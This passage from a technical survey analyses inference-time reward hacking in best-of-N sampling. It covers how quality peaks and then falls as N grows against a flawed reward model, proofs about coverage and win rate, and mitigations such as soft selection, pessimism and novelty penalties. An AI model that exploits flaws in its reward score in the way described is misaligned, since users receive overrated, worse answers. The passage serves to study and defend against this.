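Here $\alpha$ sets how fast quality rises at first, and $\beta$ (unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO) sets how fast the score's errors reduce the gain. The curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. The decline is slow because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of N. With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.3$, the gain peaks at an N of about 43 and does not disappear until N reaches about 180,000. In the example with flawed answers, the same decline took only from an N of 14 to an N of 80. How fast quality falls evidently depends on how bad the overrated answers are.

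Quality peaks at a smaller N when the training labels contain errors. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment*, cite a 2023 experiment by Dubois and others in which quality declined beyond N = 16. A quarter of the labels were noise, which is roughly how often human labellers disagree.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, define the "hacking threshold" as the N beyond which the expected true reward falls while the expected score and the KL divergence keep rising. They trained 44-million-parameter reward models on 10,000 to 80,000 pairs, with 25% noise in some runs. Each model scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. In some runs, the gold reward rose and then fell as N increased. When a reward model conflicted with the gold reward throughout, it was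 best not to select at all.

The same pattern appears with newer language models. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) drew up to 512 solutions per problem from Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and ranked them with a reward model from the OpenAssistant project. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at N = 512. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two small reward models from the more recent Skywork series. On BigBench-Hard, a set of difficult, mostly non-mathematical reasoning tasks, accuracy dropped from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%.

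Even with a very large N, choosing by an imperfect score can still be better than taking a single answer. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tested N up to 8,192 with Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, using four reward models on three sets of questions. Best-of-8,192 was more accurate on average than a single answer in ten of the twelve combinations. Both exceptions used the OpenAssistant reward model, the smallest of the four at 1.4 billion parameters. The other three reward models, including one with 7 billion parameters, improved accuracy on all three sets.

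### Can the curve turn more than once?

Anyone who increases N until quality starts to drop, and then stops, is assuming that the curve has a single peak. Khalaf and colleagues support this assumption with a theorem about best-of-N and related methods. Under the theorem, the expected true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point, so it can improve steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or decline steadily. The theorem's title describes reward hacking as inevitable, but the theorem allows steady improvement.

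As printed, the theorem covers any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose an answer is good if its score lies between the 70th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and bad otherwise. The percentile of the best of N candidates is below $u$ with probability $u^N$, so best-of-N returns a good answer with probability

$$(0.9^N - 0.7^N) + (1 - 0.999^N)$$

This is 20% for N = 1, 42% for N = 4, 5% for N = 50 and 99% for N = 5,000, so the curve turns twice. The curve turns at most once if true quality, plotted against the score's percentile, also turns at most once. That condition is plausible for many scores, and it holds for the flawed answers above, where quality rises with the score and then collapses at the very top.

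### Coverage and the worst case

Huang and colleagues ask how much quality an imperfect score must cost. They compare the selected answer with the answers of an ideal policy $\pi^*$, and define the loss as the difference in average true reward. The answer depends on two quantities. One is the score's mean squared error $\varepsilon^2$ on ordinary answers from the base model. The other is coverage, which measures how far the ideal policy is from what the base model already does:

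$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

If the ideal policy chooses evenly among the best 1% of the base model's answers, it makes each of them 100 times as likely, and $C$ is 100. A low $C$ is good because it means the base model often produces the desired answers.

No selection method can guarantee a loss below $\tfrac{1}{4}\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. For best-of-N, with rewards between 0 and 1 and leaving out constant factors, Huang and colleagues prove an upper bound of

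$$\frac{C \log(1/\varepsilon)}{N} + \sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$$

As N grows, the first term falls because the pool is more likely to contain a good answer, but the second term rises because the pool is also more likely to contain an overrated one. With the best N, the bound is about $(C\varepsilon^2)^{1/3}$, which for small errors is much larger than $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. For example, if $C$ is close to 1 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, the bound is about 0.01, while $\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$ is about 0.001.

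Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-N loses an amount proportional to $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. A simplified version shows where the square root comes from. Suppose one in every N of the base model's answers is worse than all the others by $h$, and the score overrates these answers just enough to rank them first. The score's mean squared error is then about $h^2/N$, so a mean squared error of $\varepsilon^2$ allows $h = \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$. A pool of N contains at least one such answer about 63% of the time, and best-of-N then returns one. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the expected loss is 0.13 for N = 16 and 0.25 for N = 64.

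This construction uses a different set of flawed answers for each N. For any one base model and score, the loss levels off once nearly every pool contains a flawed answer. The square root describes how the worst case grows with N, so it doesn't predict the loss curve in any one experiment.

Best-of-N does better under a stricter kind of coverage, measured by the largest ratio $\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)$ instead of the average. If that maximum is moderate, best-of-N with a well-chosen N comes close to the best achievable loss. The maximum can be much larger than the average. For example, if an ideal policy raises one answer's probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 and otherwise imitates the base model, the largest ratio is 1,000, but the average is only about 11.

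For questions with right and wrong answers, the ideal policy chooses evenly among the right ones, and the two measures coincide. The unfavourable result for best-of-N therefore applies to tasks where quality comes in degrees, such as chat or the soundness of a proof. All three main question sets in the experiments had right and wrong answers. Huang and colleagues suggest this is why best-of-N often did about as well as their own method.

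### Judging by win rate

A year later, Sriraman and Block (2026) proved in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is as good as any selection method can be, apart from a logarithmic factor. This more favorable result is consistent with the earlier one because the two rest on different definitions.

| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
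|---|---|---|
| What counts as success | Average true reward | Win rate against a fresh answer from the base model |
| Error of the score | Mean squared error | Share of random pairs in the wrong order |
| Distance of the ideal policy from the base model | Average probability ratio | Probability in excess of M times the base model's |
| Best-of-N with the best N | Can fall short of the optimum | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor |
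| Best-of-N with too large an N | Over-optimises | Over-optimises |

Win rate does not measure how much worse a losing answer is. In the example with flawed answers, the win rates are about 66%, 73% and 62% for N = 4, 16 and 64. Now suppose the flawed answers are 30 standard deviations below average instead of 3. At N = 64, average quality falls to 7 standard deviations below that of a random answer, but the win rate stays at 62% because the flawed answers already lost almost every comparison. Sriraman and Block make the same point about very good answers to explain why the earlier constructions do not carry over. Those constructions rely on rare answers with very high rewards, and missing a rare answer lowers the win rate only slightly, however good the answer is.

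A win rate counts a rare, dangerous piece of medical advice the same as a slightly dull answer. Sriraman and Block defend win rate on the grounds that preference pairs never show how much better one answer is, so the true numerical reward is partly a fiction. They also point out that multiplying every score by ten changes the squared error but not which answer is chosen. Both points are fair, but some bad answers do more harm than others whether or not the training data records it. For users who worry about dangerous answers, an average that includes the size of the harm is more useful.

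The favourable result also guarantees little for today's scores. The over-optimisation term in its bound is $N \varepsilon_{\text{pw}} \log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})$, where $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is the share of pairs the score puts in the wrong order. The factor of N appears because best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely, so the score's mistakes also become at most N times as frequent. For a score with 70% accuracy, $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$ is 0.3, and the term exceeds 1 at N = 4. A win rate cannot fall by more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing there. For the bound to be useful at N = 16, the score would have to misorder far fewer than 6% of pairs.

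Sriraman and Block extend their result to benchmarks such as AlpacaEval, where the opponent is another model, but they multiply the error term by the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for an answer to the base model's. This factor is very large if the opponent regularly gives answers that the base model almost never would.

### Choosing N on held-out answers

The simplest remedy is to measure where the peak is. One collects answers to some held-out prompts, scores them, and obtains a trustworthy judgment of each from people or a stronger model. There is no need to repeat the experiment for every N. If $q(u)$ is the average true quality of answers at percentile $u$ of the score, best-of-N has an expected quality of

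$$\int_0^1 q(u)\, N u^{N-1}\, du$$

so one set of judged answers gives the whole curve. Khalaf and colleagues find the peak by setting the derivative to zero:

$$\int_0^1 q(u)\,(1 + N \log u)\, u^{N-1}\, du = 0$$

The factor $1 + N\log u$ is negative below the percentile $e^{-1/N}$ and positive above it. That percentile is the 94th for N = 16 and the 98th for N = 64. Raising N shifts probability from answers below this percentile to answers above it. This stops helping when the answers above are no longer better on average than those below, weighted as in the formula.

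Rare flaws make the best N harder to estimate from judged answers. If one answer in 200 is flawed, a sample of 200 has a 37% chance of containing no flawed answers, in which case the estimated curve rises without limit. With 1,000 answers, that chance falls below 1%. The best N also differs between prompts, and Huang and colleagues doubt that anyone can know it for each prompt.

### Spreading the choice over several candidates

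Other methods draw a large pool but do not always return the top scorer. Soft best-of-N picks candidate $i$ at random with probability

$$\frac{e^{\lambda s_i}}{\sum_{j} e^{\lambda s_j}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ every candidate is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the rule approaches ordinary best-of-N. For the four scores in the first section (0.2, 1.7, −0.4 and 1.1), the top candidate has a 53% chance of being chosen with $\lambda = 1$ and an 85% chance with $\lambda = 3$. Unlike best-of-N, this rule depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every log-ratio has the same effect as doubling $\lambda$, so a value that suits one scoring pair may not suit another. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by converting scores to percentiles when they tune the method.

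One test of soft selection used 60,000 answers to a single prompt, with a score that matched the true reward except in its top range, where higher scores meant lower true reward. When this reversal affected the top 5% of answers, the best $\lambda$ gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N once N reached about 50. In tests with trained reward models, tuning $\lambda$ preserved the peak quality at large N. Both results use a $\lambda$ tuned on true rewards, so soft selection still needs trustworthy judgments.

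Sriraman and Block propose an even simpler rule: choose at random among the top $N/M$ candidates, rounded up. For N up to M, this is ordinary best-of-N. For larger N, the rule chooses from roughly the top $1/M$ of the base model's answers, and no answer becomes much more than M times as likely as it was under the base model. In the example with flawed answers, with N = 64 and M = 16, the rule picks one of the top four. A flawed answer reaches the user about 8% of the time, instead of 27% with best-of-64. The expected gain is about 0.8, compared with 0.20 for best-of-64 and 0.75 for best-of-16. As N grows further, the gain levels off instead of falling. Someone still has to choose M, and the paper is purely theoretical. Sriraman and Block expect ordinary best-of-N to remain the usual choice.

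The method of Huang and colleagues, which they call inference-time pessimism, gives each candidate a weight of

$$w_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s_i - \tau}{\beta}\right)$$

where $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and the program chooses the cut-off $\tau$ so that the weights average 1. It then goes through the candidates and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. Take scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. With $\beta = 0.1$ the cut-off is 0.5, and the last two candidates have weights of 1 and 3, so the rule favours the best one by three to one. With $\beta = 0.3$ the cut-off drops to 0.2, and the best candidate outweighs the next two only by 3 to 2 and 3 to 1. An extreme score raises a candidate's weight in proportion, not exponentially as in soft best-of-N, which limits the damage from an overrated answer. Huang and colleagues prove that with the right $\beta$, the method reaches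 the best achievable loss for average reward, and that its guarantee does not weaken as N grows.

The table gives their results for Phi-3-Mini with N = 8,192, as the percentage increase in accuracy over a single answer. MMLU is a set of exam questions, and the table covers only its mathematics and chemistry parts.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, pessimism | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, pessimism | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, pessimism |
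|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant, 1.4 billion parameters | −5.6 | **0.9** | −5.6 | **−0.7** | 3.3 | **3.4** |
| Gemma, 2 billion | 4.1 | **5.6** | 7.6 | **14.3** | 15.4 | **18.4** |
| Llama, 3 billion | **12.1** | 12.0 | **25.4** | 24.5 | **41.7** | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM, 7 billion | **13.1** | 12.4 | 16.2 | **21.1** | 21.7 | **26.7** |

Pessimism did better in eight of the twelve cases, but many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours pessimism, because Huang and colleagues used the best $\beta$ for each case but kept best-of-N at a fixed, very large N. Pessimism helped most clearly with the weakest reward model, where it undid most of the harm from the large N.

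### Penalising unusual or long answers

If a score is least reliable on unusual answers, one can subtract a penalty for being unusual and then choose the highest total. Jinnai and colleagues introduced two versions. The first uses the KL divergence between a policy that always gives answer $y$ and the reference model. That divergence is simply $-\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, so the rule becomes

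$$\underset{i}{\arg\max}\;\; s(x, y_i) + \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

Ichihara and colleagues connect this penalty to planning for the worst case. Suppose an adversary may lower the reward of each answer by $\Delta(y)$, as long as the average of $e^{\Delta(y)/\beta}$ under the reference model is at most 1. The adversary can then lower the reward of an answer with probability $p$ by at most $\beta\log(1/p)$, which equals the penalty. The rule therefore favors answers that would still look good if the score were as wrong as this constraint allows. The theorem they rely on covers a version of the rule that chooses at random, not the version that returns a single best candidate.

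This penalty grows with length, which the second version avoids by comparing meanings. It converts each candidate to a list of numbers that represents its content and penalises the candidate's average distance from the rest of the pool. An answer unlike all the others therefore needs a much higher score to win. With the cosine distance that Jinnai and colleagues used, the program needs only one comparison per candidate. If every vector is scaled to length 1, a candidate's average distance to all candidates equals 1 minus its inner product with the pool's mean vector. Yu and colleagues dismiss the method as impractical because the number of pairs grows with the square of N, but that objection doesn't apply to cosine distance.

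Ichihara and colleagues also tried penalizing length directly. They report that on two sets of chat prompts, this simple penalty did at least as well as the more complicated ones. That fits the common finding that reward models overrate long answers, but a length penalty would work poorly for questions that need a long answer.

The penalty that Yu and colleagues call caution uses the reward model's own hidden states. They train a small second network to reproduce the hidden state at one layer of the reward model, using ordinary answers from the base model. Its predictions are accurate for familiar text and poor for unfamiliar text, so the size of its error indicates how unusual an answer is. Selection then uses

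$$s(x,y) - \lambda\,\big\| P(x,y) - T(x,y) \big\|^2$$

where $T$ is the true hidden state and $P$ the prediction. The table shows accuracy in per cent at the best N and at N = 512. The second network learned only from GSM8K.

| Task | Reward only, best N | Reward only, N = 512 | With caution, best N | With caution, N = 512 | Penalty only, best N | Penalty only, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
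| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | **82.6** | **81.1** | 81.3 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | **13.6** | **11.9** |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | **22.9** | **22.1** |

On GSM8K, caution beat the reward model by 3.3 points even at the reward model's best N, and lost only 1.5 points by N = 512. (Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as continuous, but their table shows this small decline.) On the two harder tasks, dropping the reward and choosing the most familiar-looking answer worked best, so the reward model was evidently making results worse there.

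The penalty may partly detect format. In one example from Yu and colleagues, the solution that the reward model scored highest out of 1,000 was long, wrong and missing the required final line. The penalty moved it to 996th place. The network behind the penalty had learned from solutions that mostly followed the format, so a missing final line would make an answer look unusual regardless of the quality of its reasoning.

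A larger second network reproduced the hidden states with about half the error of the smaller ones but selected worse answers, probably because it also predicted unusual text accurately. Reproducing the output of a random network is a standard technique for measuring novelty, but it gave an accuracy of at most 74.9% at N = 512, compared with 81.0% for reproducing the reward model's hidden states at the same penalty weight.

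A system can also decline to answer. In the film-review test by Rho and Lee, ordinary best-of-N returned unacceptable answers more than twice as often at N = 32 as at N = 1. When set to withhold any answer that did not pass a threshold of acceptability, their method reduced such failures by 70%. A threshold helps when every answer in the pool scores badly, but it would not catch the flawed answers in the opening example, because they have the highest scores.

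### Do implicit scores fail sooner?

Best-of-N sampling probably over-optimises an implicit score at a smaller N than an explicit one, because the implicit score depends more on particular words. A larger pool is more likely to contain a weak answer that happens to use the words the score rewards.

The implicit score is also a sum over tokens, so its random errors add up. Suppose each token contributes an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The total error has a standard deviation of 1 for an answer of 100 tokens and 2 for one of 400. If half the candidates are short and half are long, and all are equally good, best-of-N picks a long one about 62% of the time at N = 4 and about 98% of the time at N = 64. The score doesn't favor long answers on average here, but picking the highest score does, because the largest errors tend to occur in the long answers.

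Very improbable text is another risk because the log-ratio divides by the reference model's probability, so a tiny absolute change in probability can produce a large score. If the reference model gives some odd token a probability of 1 in 3 million and the tuned model gives it 1 in 20,000, that token adds 5 to the score, which is more than the winning answer's total of 3 in the earlier example with three candidates. The base model produces more such tokens as it writes more candidates.

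Research on training with DPO and similar methods offers indirect support. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov and others, 2024) found that the tuned model's win rate first rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model, often within the first pass through the data. But the win rate measures the answers the tuned model wrote. The mathematics experiments showed that a model can get worse at writing answers while getting better at ranking them, so this is only weak evidence about best-of-N.

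The direct evidence comes from mathematics and suggests the opposite. When Yuan and colleagues ranked the same candidates with both types of score, accuracy rose as much between N = 4 and N = 64 with the DPO score as with the best explicit scorer. Of the scorers tabulated earlier, only the implicit KTO version declined, by just 0.4 points. In the GSM8K test by Hosseini and colleagues, accuracy kept improving up to a larger N with the DPO verifier than with the conventional one. But these tests ended at N = 64 and N = 128, while Yu and colleagues measured a decline with 512 candidates, so the implicit scores may not have reached their limit.

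The token-level weakness is best documented in chat, so one would expect the implicit score to fail there first. The two AlpacaEval papers cannot show whether it does, because neither varies N for a fixed base model.

The risk from improbable text, at least, is easy to remedy. Adding the penalty $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ with a weight of 1 to the implicit score cancels the reference model's term and leaves $\log \pi_{\text{tuned}}(y \mid x)$. Leaving out the reference model, as Yuan and colleagues did with almost no loss of accuracy, is thus the same as penalising answers to which the reference model assigns low probability. The resulting score favours short answers, as any plain log-probability does. A weight between 0 and 1 would be a compromise, which one could tune on held-out answers together with N.
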